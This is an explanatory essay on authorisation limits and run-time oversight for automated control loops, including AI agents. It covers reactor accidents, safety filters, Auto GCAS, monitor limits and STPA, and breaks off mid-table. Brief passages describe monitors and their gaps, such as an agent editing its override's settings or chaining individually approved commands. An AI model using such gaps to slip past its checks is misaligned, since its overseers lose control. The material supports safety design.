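# Oversight and authorisation limits for automated systems that sense and act

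## Control loops, authority, and how a working loop can be unsafe

Designers use authorisation limits to restrict what an automated system may do, and oversight to monitor what it does. A system that senses and acts runs what engineers call a control loop, in which it measures something, decides, acts and measures again, usually without waiting for a person. Thermostats, autopilots and trading programs all run control loops. Software agents built on language models (AI systems that generate text and computer code) now do too, so people who work on these agents face problems that chemical and aerospace engineers have argued over for decades.

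### The parts of a loop

Take a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. A thermometer, the sensor, reads the temperature. The controller, the part of the loop that decides, compares the reading with a target value called the setpoint and works out how much cooling water to supply. A valve carries out the decision, which makes it the actuator. The reactor itself is the controlled process: it warms or cools, and the thermometer reads again. The controller can be very simple. One common rule is

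valve opening = base opening + gain × (measured temperature − setpoint)

With a setpoint of 80 °C and a gain of 5 percentage points per degree, a reading of 83 °C opens the valve 15 points beyond its base position. The extra water cools the reactor, the error shrinks and the valve closes again.

A software agent that looks after a company's website also works as a control loop. Its sensors are the alerts from the servers, for example that a fifth of page requests are failing. Its setpoint is a written instruction to keep failures below 1 percent. The controller is a language model, which decides to restart two servers and sends the command through the cloud provider's software interface, the actuator. The servers are the controlled process, and the next alerts close the loop. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents in much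 the same terms, as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and take actions such as calling software interfaces, searching the web and working on databases.

Both controllers act on a process model, which Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes as a controller's internal picture of the state of the thing it controls, kept up to date by feedback. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, divides the process model into the current state of the process, the desired state and the ways the process can change. For the reactor, the process model may be a few stored numbers. For the agent, it is the alerts and earlier exchanges the language model has received, plus whatever the language model absorbed in training. When feedback is wrong, missing or late, either controller's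 process model becomes inaccurate, and the controller issues commands that suit a different situation.

### Authority and authorisation scope

A controller's authority is what it can actually do: how far, how fast, how often, for how long and to what. This depends on things like pipe diameters, motors and passwords. Its authorisation scope is what rules and instructions permit it to do, to which objects, for whom and until when. Usage varies. Leveson, for example, represents authority by the control actions assigned to a controller, which combines the two ideas.

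Permission and authority, in the sense used above, don't always go together. An agent instructed only to restart servers may hold a password that also lets it delete them. People can also have permission to act but lack the authority. When a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014, the staff presumably had permission to close three remote-controlled containment valves. But Leveson reports that the valves would not work remotely, and the fire was too fierce for anyone to go and work them by hand straight away.

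A limit on either loop can have several dimensions. The values below are invented, but each row shows a kind of limit that an engineer could set for both loops.

| Dimension | Reactor | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Valve between 10 and 90 percent open | Between 4 and 40 servers running |
| Rate | Valve moves at most 5 points a second | At most one server added or removed a minute |
| Number of repetitions | Three automatic restarts of a pump | Three restarts of the same server |
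| Duration | Full cooling for at most 20 minutes | Extra servers for at most two hours |
| Cumulative effect | Total catalyst added per batch | Total spending per day |
| Objects touched | The valves of this reactor only | Web servers, never the customer database |
| Expiry | Permission ends with the batch | Password lapses after an hour |

A limit on one dimension rarely substitutes for a limit on another. A single restart is within any sensible range, but fifty in an hour can take the website down. Duration and expiry look similar, but a duration limit ends an action, while expiry ends the permission to start one.

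Writing down a limit does not make a system stay within it. A monitor is a component that checks whether the loop is within its limits, and enforcement is a mechanism that blocks, changes or reverses any action outside them, regardless of the controller's goal. An over-authorised system is one whose authority exceeds what its task needs or what its monitoring can catch. The agent that restarts servers and could delete them has more authority than its task needs. An agent that needs all its permissions can still be over-authorised. If it can make 200 changes a minute and its monitor checks the servers every five minutes, it can make 1,000 changes between checks. A designer could fix this by slowing the agent or having the monitor check more often, without changing the list of permitted actions.

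### Performance, reliability and safety

Saying that a loop "works" may mean that it reaches its target (performance) or that its parts meet their specifications (reliability). Safety means that the whole system stays out of hazards. A hazard, roughly as Leveson defines a hazardous state, is a system state that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Only reliability is defined relative to a specification, so a chemical plant can reliably turn out its product on schedule for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach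 to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes making its product as a chemical plant's purpose and safety as a constraint on how it may do so. A loop that controls only for production will not enforce that constraint unless somebody builds it in.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs signalled contact with the ground. The legs also produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. According to Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, the software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the spurious signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The legs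 behaved normally and the software met its requirements, which did not mention the spurious signals, so testing each against its own specification would have found no fault.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. A lift whose brakes clamp shut whenever the power dips may strand its passengers every week, but it does not fall. Engineers call this design fail-safe because its failures lead to a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without harm. The same is true of people. An operator who departs from a written procedure is unreliable by definition, but Leveson points out that operators have often prevented accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the circumstances. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to the accident by following their training.

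### The reactor that overheated

The standard example of a working loop that did harm is a batch reactor in England, which Leveson uses in her book to argue that safety and reliability are different properties. Trevor Kletz gave an early account in *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a safety newsletter he wrote for the chemical company ICI in October 1981. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) now makes it available.

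A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its reflux condenser, which carried heat away by turning vapour from the boiling mixture back into liquid. The programmers had set the computer to leave every controlled variable where it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere on the plant. One day, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and froze its outputs, so the cooling flow stayed low. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal and the signal false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere.

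Holding everything still may well be cautious for a process in a steady state, but a reactor that has just received catalyst is not in one. *Chemical Accident Prevention & Preparedness*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the heat a reaction produces can grow exponentially with temperature, while the cooling capacity grows only linearly. In a made-up example, a reaction produces 60 units of heat at 80 °C and twice as much for every further 10 degrees, while a fixed flow of water at 20 °C removes one unit for each degree of difference. At 80 °C the reaction produces 60 units and the water removes 60. At 90 °C the figures are 120 and 70, and at 100 °C they are 240 and 80. Such a reactor stays at 80 °C only because the controller keeps adjusting the water. If the valve is frozen, a small rise in temperature makes the reaction produce more heat than the water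 can remove, so the temperature keeps rising.

The computer's rule made this accident possible, although a better sensor would have prevented it that day. The oil signal was false, so something in the sensor or its wiring failed. Leveson and Stephanopoulos therefore slightly overstate their case when they say that no component failed and that more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Their argument still holds, because the computer would have held the cooling water flow constant in the same way if the oil had really been low. Any other real fault at that point in a batch would have had the same effect.

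Another incident in the IChemE newsletter involved a microprocessor that should have switched off all its output signals after a power failure of more than 20 seconds. Instead, it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. That equipment was faulty, and the remedy was equipment that met the specification, whereas in the batch reactor the specification was at fault. A team had carried out a hazard study of the reactor plant beforehand, but its members treated the computer as a "black box" and did not ask what it would do in each abnormal situation. Kletz wanted such teams to go through every possible deviation, ask how the computer would respond and what would follow, and consider independent back-up systems where the result would be dangerous. He also objected to blanket instructions such as "when a fault develops, do this", because the right action during start-up may be wrong later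 in a batch.

The computer also had no more authority than its task needed. It controlled catalyst and cooling water, and the batch required both. The harm came from a command the computer did not issue, because a rule suspended its authority just when the command was needed.

A similar accident happened at Moerdijk more than thirty years later. As the reactors warmed up after a maintenance stop, an unforeseen reaction began to produce gas. The liquid in a separation vessel rose past its maximum, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, the stack where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. In Leveson's analysis, the protective devices all worked as designed. The process control system was configured for normal operation and gave the operators little or no help during a start-up.

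### When a learned model decides

Anyone who had asked what the reactor's computer would do on a gearbox alarm in mid-batch could have found the rule in its code. Thomas observes that software always behaves as its programmers wrote it, so unsafe behaviour is present from the beginning. A learned model has no such line of code to read. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs score well on examples, and the behaviour is spread across all the weights. Engineers mostly find out what the model will do by trying it, which covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. Kletz's question is still the right one to ask about a large model, but the answer is usually how often the model behaved a certain way in tests.

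The actions also differ. A valve position is a single number between closed and open, so an engineer with enough time can tabulate the consequences. A language model writes its commands as text, and commands that are harmless individually can be harmful in sequence. For example, an agent might copy a set of files to a new location, delete the originals to save space, and later delete the copies because nothing appears to be using them. A check that looks at one command at a time might approve all three, even though together they destroy the data.

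A language model also adds a variable delay to the loop. An ordinary industrial controller runs at fixed intervals, but a language model takes longer when it writes more or calls more tools, and it may have to wait for a busy server. If the reactor described at the start of this section warms by 2 °C a minute, a decision that takes five seconds rests on a reading less than 0.2 degrees out of date. A decision that takes three minutes rests on a reading 6 degrees out of date, and at a gain of 5 points per degree that puts the valve 30 points from where it should be. Designers can compensate fairly well for a constant delay, but when the delay ranges from seconds to minutes they have to plan for the longest one.

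Nosrati and colleagues argue that in robots and other physical systems, a language model's high-level reasoning has to fit the low-level controllers beneath it, and the task demands precision and physical feasibility. Letting the model choose setpoints while a conventional controller operates the valve removes much of the timing problem, but the controller will still drive the process toward a bad setpoint. Operators now mostly supervise automation and have to work out what state it is in, and Leveson expects AI in process control to make their confusion worse.

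### Where safety should come from

Engineers and researchers propose five main ways to limit what an automated system may do. Some prove mathematically that the system cannot cross a set boundary, with an independent mechanism to override any command that would cross it. Others derive the limits by analysing the hazards of the whole system, including its people and organisations. A third approach, from computer security, gives a controller only the permissions its current task needs, a rule known as least privilege. Many laws and operating procedures require a person to make the final decision on consequential actions. The most recent proposal is to have AI models check the actions of automated systems, on the grounds that people cannot keep up with them.

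These views are compatible up to a point, and real systems often combine several. They part on four questions:

- Can the right limits be written before the system runs?
- Can a person intervene in time?
- Is there always a safe way to stop?
- Do enforced limits match the intended ones?

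## The case for a proven boundary with an independent override

Engineers who favour a proven boundary accept that nobody can verify a large learned model, but they argue that verifying it is unnecessary. A designer can instead place a small, simple component between the AI controller and the actuator, and prove that this component always keeps the system in a region where harm can still be avoided. The controller is free to act within that region, and the component changes or replaces any command that would take the system outside it.

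*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the main reasons for this design. The proof covers only the small component, so it doesn't get harder as the main controller gets more complicated, and developers don't have to repeat it when they change the main controller. The proof also doesn't depend on where a command comes from, so the same component works for a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot. Testing alone cannot give the same assurance at aviation standards, which require the most serious failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying.

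The quality of the main controller still matters. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance, their name for the approach, as a way to add confidence, and still expect designers to have some confidence in the main controller. The main controller must also be unable to tamper with the override. A proven boundary does not constrain a software agent that can edit the override's settings.

### Regions a system can stay inside

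Designers start by listing the states they will not accept, such as contact with an obstacle. All the other states make up the constraint set. A system can be in the constraint set and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

The override therefore has to protect a smaller region, called an invariant set. A set of states is invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The set is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one command within the actuator's limits keeps the system inside. A safe set is an invariant set that contains none of the forbidden states. The largest safe control-invariant set contains every state from which harm is still avoidable.

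Finding some safe set is usually easy, but finding one large enough for the system to do its job is difficult. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, point out that a robot surrounded by fixed obstacles can stay safe by never moving, although customers may have no use for it.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

A barrier function, written h, turns the safe set into a number that a computer can check. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The override then allows only commands that satisfy

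dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. Far from the boundary h is large, so the margin may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A margin that shrinks at the fastest permitted rate follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without crossing it. If at every state in the set some available command satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

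A safety filter uses this condition to correct the main controller as little as possible. In each cycle it takes the command the main controller wants, u_des, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the commands u that the actuator can carry out, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If u_des already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. In many physical systems, a command's effect is proportional to its size, so finding that command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

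Take a vehicle moving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m ahead, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. A natural barrier function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a) = 50 − 40 = 10 m

While the vehicle brakes at a rate b, the distance d shrinks by v metres a second, and the stopping distance shrinks by vb/a metres a second. The margin therefore changes at the rate

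dh/dt = −v + vb/a = −v(1 − b/a)

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for b gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second, that is 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s². If the main controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes the command on. If the main controller commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If that command continues, the required braking rises to about 3.9 m/s² after one second and 4.5 m/s² after two. At h = 0 the formula requires the full 5 m/s².

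The choice of α determines when the filter intervenes. At α = 0.5 the same vehicle would have to brake at 3.75 m/s² immediately, whereas at α = 2 it would not have to brake yet but would have to brake harder later.

At 20 m/s, a half-second delay uses up the entire 10 m margin. After that, only full braking can stop the vehicle in time, and with any further delay even that won't be enough. The filter, its sensors and the brakes must therefore respond quickly, but the main controller can be much slower. A language model can take three minutes to reach a decision without endangering the vehicle, as long as the filter keeps checking the latest command against fresh measurements many times a second.

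### Finding the region

The physics of braking is simple enough for an engineer to write down h by hand. For more complicated systems, engineers can compute the safe set by reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can or must reach from a given starting point. One version works backwards from the forbidden states. It finds the states from which every possible command would lead to a forbidden state in the next moment, adds them to the forbidden ones, and repeats until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the largest safe set. To allow for wind or worn parts, the analysis also counts a state as unsafe if some disturbance within stated bounds could force the system into a forbidden state whatever the command.

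Another version works forwards while the system is running. It simulates a recovery manoeuvre from the present state and checks that the manoeuvre avoids every forbidden state and ends somewhere the system can remain safely. For a car this may be a standstill, for an aeroplane a circle in clear air, and for a spacecraft a stable orbit. Simulating one path takes much less computation than mapping every state, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast becomes more sensitive to errors as the path gets longer. The method can also be too cautious. A car that simulates only braking will treat a state as unsafe even if it could easily have steered round the obstacle.

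### Switching to a backup controller

The filter in the vehicle example adjusts the main controller's command. The Simplex architecture, an older form of run-time assurance, switches to a different controller altogether. A version that simulates the recovery does the following in every cycle:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in after carrying out that command for one cycle.
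3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup controller's recovery.
4. If the recovery avoids every forbidden state and ends in a safe one, the decision logic sends the proposed command to the actuator.
5. If it does not, the decision logic sends the backup controller's command.

The monitor and backup keep the system safe by induction. Suppose the backup can recover at the start of a cycle. If the monitor shows that the backup could still recover after the proposed command, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over now, while it can still recover. In both cases, the backup can also recover at the start of the next cycle.

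The argument fails if the monitor checks only the present state and not the next one. Suppose the vehicle is 41 m from the obstacle, still at 20 m/s, and the monitor runs ten times a second. Full braking would stop the vehicle in 40 m, so a monitor that checked only the present state would let the main controller hold its speed. One cycle later the vehicle would have travelled another 2 m, leaving 39 m, which is too short to stop in. The switch must also allow for slow actuators. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, it has to come 6 m earlier.

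The backup controller is usually simple enough to verify, but it doesn't have to be. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which the backup is itself a neural network that proposes recovery paths. The monitor tests each path in simulation, and if the latest one fails, the system follows the last one that passed. The proof then depends on the monitor and its simulation model.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched design returns control as soon as the danger has passed. If the main controller then heads back to the boundary, the system can switch between the two controllers many times a second, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person looking at the problem and releasing the system. Filters that adjust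 commands gradually avoid most of this switching but need more computing.

### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since late 2014. The pilot is the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

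The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares this with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the recovery. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull of 5g. The engineers chose a fixed manoeuvre rather than having the system calculate the best escape for each situation, because they could verify it in advance and pilots already knew it from training.

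The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that putting collision prevention last, even though it is the system's purpose, was critical to the system's acceptance. Under "do no harm", Auto GCAS does not engage during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for instance, could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Under "do not interfere", it stays inactive during landings, and pilots can reduce its safety buffers or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and they would then lose its protection.

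To work out how long the system should wait before starting a recovery, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much time was left when each pilot pulled out, with zero as the point where the aircraft would just scrape the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have acted before then, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time left shouldn't annoy anyone.

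Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, which presumably includes a later incident. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the same totals from the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a further recovery, of an F-22 in 2020. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on two of its aircraft types.

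Both organisations that publish a count of saves helped develop the system. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone, which is easy when the pilot is unconscious. The counts also don't show how often the system failed to act. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of accidents in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground, but that figure is an estimate of its capability.

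The problem also suits the method unusually well. Mountains don't move, engineers know very accurately how an F-16 flies, and the aircraft can nearly always reach safety by climbing. Few of the loops people now want to hand to AI systems have all these advantages.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked a more general question in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000): which policies can a run-time monitor enforce at all? He considered monitors that observe a program one step at a time and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can see what the program has done so far, but not what it would do later. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

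- Whether a run of the program complies depends on that run alone, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens afterwards can put it right.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so at some definite point, after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, and summarise them as "nothing bad happens". An example is "the agent never deletes the customer database". If the agent issues a command to delete the database, the monitor halts the agent before the command takes effect.

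"The agent eventually restores every failed server" is different, because the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken this policy and so never has grounds to halt it. However long a server has been down, the agent may still restore it. Computer scientists call policies that require something good to happen eventually liveness properties. Adding a deadline helps only partly. "The agent restores every failed server within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a run breaks it at a definite moment. But halting the agent at nine minutes and 59 seconds leaves the server down, and the deadline is still missed.

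A monitor that sees only one run can't enforce policies that depend on comparing runs, including some that people care about. Suppose an agent's replies must not reveal whether a particular person is a customer. Whether a reply reveals this depends on what the agent would have written if the person had not been a customer, which the monitor can't find out.

Schneider's monitors protect by halting a program, which is less useful when the program controls a physical process. For example, halting the batch reactor's computer in mid-batch would have left the cooling flow too low, just as the computer's own rule did. Run-time assurance can do more because it substitutes its own command, such as increasing the cooling flow. But designers have to find a recovery that works from every state in the safe set, which is hardest for systems that cannot safely stop.

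The result also limits what a barrier function can guarantee. "The system never leaves the safe set" is a safety property, so even a filter that enforces it perfectly does not ensure that the vehicle ever reaches its destination.

### Wrong models, noisy sensors and late commands

Every proof of this kind applies to a mathematical model of the system. If the road in the vehicle example is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/8 = 50 m and the real margin is zero. A filter that still assumes 5 m/s² calculates a margin of 10 m and accepts gentle braking, so the vehicle hits the obstacle.

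Hsu and colleagues reply that the guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failure, and that critics misread it as a promise of absolute safety. Designers can widen those conditions by proving invariance for the worst case within stated bounds, for example for any braking limit between 4 and 5 m/s², but this shrinks the safe set. On a dry road, that filter would brake at 50 m, as hard as its assumed limit allows, when the vehicle still has 10 m to spare. Designers can instead accept a small probability of failure, which Hsu and colleagues consider reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are more doubtful about cars, because statistical assessments tend to overlook rare events, which are often the dangerous ones.

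Noise causes a different problem, because a standard filter calculates how fast h is changing from the latest measurements, and small random errors can make it seem to change very fast. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) shows that the filter's commands can then jump rapidly, or that the optimisation can have no solution within the actuator's limits. The problem is worst where a command affects the protected quantity only through several intermediate stages. Engineers often smooth the measurements first, but smoothing introduces a lag. If the smoothed distance is a quarter of a second old, a vehicle approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s is 5 m closer to it than the filter calculates.

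Malik addresses this by building the smoothing into the barrier condition, so that the proof accounts for the lag. In simulations of a system with three such stages, the modified filter kept every run safe and reduced the variation in its commands by more than 99 percent compared with conventional barrier methods. Simulations can't establish how well it would work with real sensors, whose noise is seldom as regular as simulated noise.

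Standard filters also assume that the controller knows where every obstacle is. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) drops this assumption. Its filter ignores an obstacle beyond sensor range and phases in the barrier condition as the obstacle comes closer, and the paper proves that the system still stays in its safe set. But the proof allows commands of any size, and real brakes have limited force. A vehicle that needs 40 m to stop and can see only 30 m ahead cannot brake in time for a stationary obstacle, even with a filter. Its speed has to be limited so that it can stop within sensor range.

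Timing is easier to deal with, at least in the filter itself. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that an action can be out of date before a robot carries it out. If the delay has a known maximum, a designer can subtract the distance travelled in that time from the margin. In a delay of 0.3 seconds the vehicle travels 6 m, so its margin falls from 10 m to 4 m. Filters can also be fast. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) report in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that engineers at Bosch tested one on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. In the test, the filter never took longer than about 28 microseconds.

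### Filters that stall or destabilise a system

A filter can do exactly what its proof requires and still keep the system from reaching its goal. Suppose the main controller is driving a robot forward to a goal directly behind a round pillar. Near the pillar, the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition is to cancel the forward motion, and nothing in the calculation favours going left or right, so the robot stops and stays there. Smaili and Berkane cite several analyses showing that barrier filters can create such resting points where the original controller had none. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the exit instead. Better planning in the main controller can often prevent this, but the filter's proof cannot rule it out, because reaching the goal is a liveness property.

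Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe a more dangerous failure, in which the filter keeps the protected quantity within its limit while another part of the system runs away. Their simplest example has three quantities. The command u changes x₂, which changes x₁, and both of them affect x₃:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u, dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

Here a is a fixed property of the system, and the limit is that x₁ must not fall below zero. The original controller brings all three quantities to rest. With a = −1, x₃ settles by itself, and adding the filter does little harm. With a = 1, x₃ tends to grow by itself, and the original controller prevents this by briefly making x₁ fall fast. The filter blocks that fast fall because its barrier condition limits how fast x₁ may fall. Under the filter, 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative, so once x₃ is positive it grows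 without bound. In the simulation, x₁ stayed above zero throughout, with or without the filter.

A second simulation used a cart with a pole balanced on it, a standard test problem. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. Adding a control rule to steady the cart did not stop the drift when the filter was set cautiously. When the filter was set to let the pole approach its limit five times as quickly, everything stayed within bounds.

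Control engineers have long known that in some systems, the hidden parts become unstable when a controller holds the visible part steady. They call a system minimum phase if its hidden parts settle down instead. Choi and colleagues adapt this test to safety filters and advise designers to apply it before using one. For linear systems with a single command, they show that the filter can keep the whole system bounded only if the hidden part is stable by itself. If it isn't, they conclude that the designer must not use the filter.

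One remedy is to limit the hidden quantity too, so that the safe set covers the cart's position as well as the pole's angle. This works only if somebody realises that the cart matters, and the proof doesn't help with that. Each added limit also makes the safe set harder to compute.

### Systems with many dimensions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, the most general form of reachability analysis, divides the range of each quantity into small steps and examines every combination. With 100 steps for each quantity, a vehicle described by position and speed has 10,000 combinations, and a system with six quantities has a trillion. Wabersich and colleagues say that this method is usually practical only for systems with fewer than six quantities.

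Wabersich and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, with limits that form a convex shape (one without dents). For these, engineers can compute invariant sets in many dimensions. Wabersich and colleagues show how to turn such a set directly into a barrier function, by measuring how far the set could shrink before the present state fell outside it. A number s between 0 and 1 sets how early the filter acts, since the margin after each step must be at least (1 − s) times the margin before it. They tested the method in simulation on a chain of pendulums described by ten quantities, as well as on the electric motor. They also offer a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

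For nonlinear systems, designers can simulate a single recovery path, as Auto GCAS does. This avoids the trillion combinations, but the simulation still needs an accurate model and a manoeuvre that works.

Enforcing several boundaries at once is difficult even when each is simple. A low-flying drone may be about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, and avoiding one can cause the other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with a separate monitor for each boundary. It deals with the most critical danger first and may leave the permitted area to avoid the ground. A single system that considers all the boundaries together can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

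Software agents are harder still, because most of what they act on has no equations of motion. The same reasoning applies when the harm is a running total, such as money spent. Suppose a cloud agent may spend 1,000 dollars a day and has spent 700, and safely shutting down what it is already running would cost another 200, which leaves a margin of 100 dollars. An order for 150 dollars would keep its spending below the limit but leave too little to shut down safely, so an override should refuse it. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a change to a database will damage a customer's business. An engineer can still write rules for the agent and enforce them, but the proof then shows only that the agent follows those rules.

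## The case for deriving limits from the hazards of the whole system

A monitor can enforce only the rules that somebody has thought to write. Some safety engineers argue that nobody can find the right rules by studying the controller alone, because a system can have an accident even when every part does what its designers intended, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. These engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work backwards through the whole system of machines, people and organisations to determine what each controller must do and must never do.

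A landing in Moscow in 2012 shows what can go wrong when designers consider one part at a time. Thrust reversers slow an airliner on the runway by turning its engines' thrust forwards. Because they are dangerous in flight, the software kept them locked until switches on the wheels detected the aircraft's weight. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), the aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches did not detect its weight. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and commanded high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still locked, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards and it hit a highway embankment. The aircraft needed a second rule, such as keeping the engines from going to high power after touchdown until the reversers had opened, but an engineer who studied only the lock would have had no reason to write one.

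### The steps of STPA

The best-known method for deriving limits in this way is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which Leveson and Thomas wrote the handbook. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with which commands and what feedback.
3. They go through every command and ask in which circumstances it would lead to a hazard. A command that leads to a hazard in a given context is an unsafe control action.
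4. They work out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give the command when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives the command when it causes a hazard.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stays in force too long or ends too soon.

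Leveson and Thomas describe these four categories as provably complete. That is plausible, since a command is either absent or present, and one that is present can be wrong only in what it orders, when it starts or how long it lasts. But analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each error would be dangerous themselves, so they can work through all four categories and still miss dangers.

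In STPA, analysts consider the worst case. They record an unsafe control action even if an existing safeguard would probably catch it, because the safeguard may fail. They then invert each unsafe action to get a limit. For example, "the brakes engage during a normal take-off" becomes "the brake controller must not engage the brakes during a normal take-off".

### An AI agent that doses drinking water

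Suppose a town takes its water from a river. The water flows through a treatment works at 10,000 litres a minute, passes a pump that adds chlorine, and then spends half an hour in a tank while the chlorine kills microbes. An AI agent sets the pump's rate. At 20 grams of chlorine a minute, each litre receives 2 milligrams. The agent reads the flow, the cloudiness of the river water and the residual chlorine, which is the chlorine left when the water leaves the tank. This example is fictional, but its higher levels of control resemble those that Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, worked out for the public water system in Ontario, Canada.

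The losses are that people fall ill from the water, or that the town has none. Three hazards could lead to them:

- Water leaves the works with too little disinfection.
- Water leaves the works with too much chlorine.
- The works supplies too little water.

"The pump breaks" is not on the list because it is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes until later, since naming a few components early makes it easy to overlook other causes of the same hazard. The third hazard rules out closing the outlet whenever anything looks odd, which would keep bad water out of the pipes but leave the town without water.

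Analysts restate each hazard as a limit on the whole waterworks, such as "water must not leave with too little disinfection". They also specify what must happen if a limit is breached. In Leveson's Ontario design, the health authorities must find out about contamination and tell the public to boil their water.

The control structure might look like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
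| Health authority | Tells the public to boil water | Laboratory results, reports from doctors |
| Works manager | Sets the agent's permitted range, assigns staff | Shift reports, laboratory results |
| Operator | Takes over dosing, closes the outlet | Alarms, instrument readings, the agent's messages |
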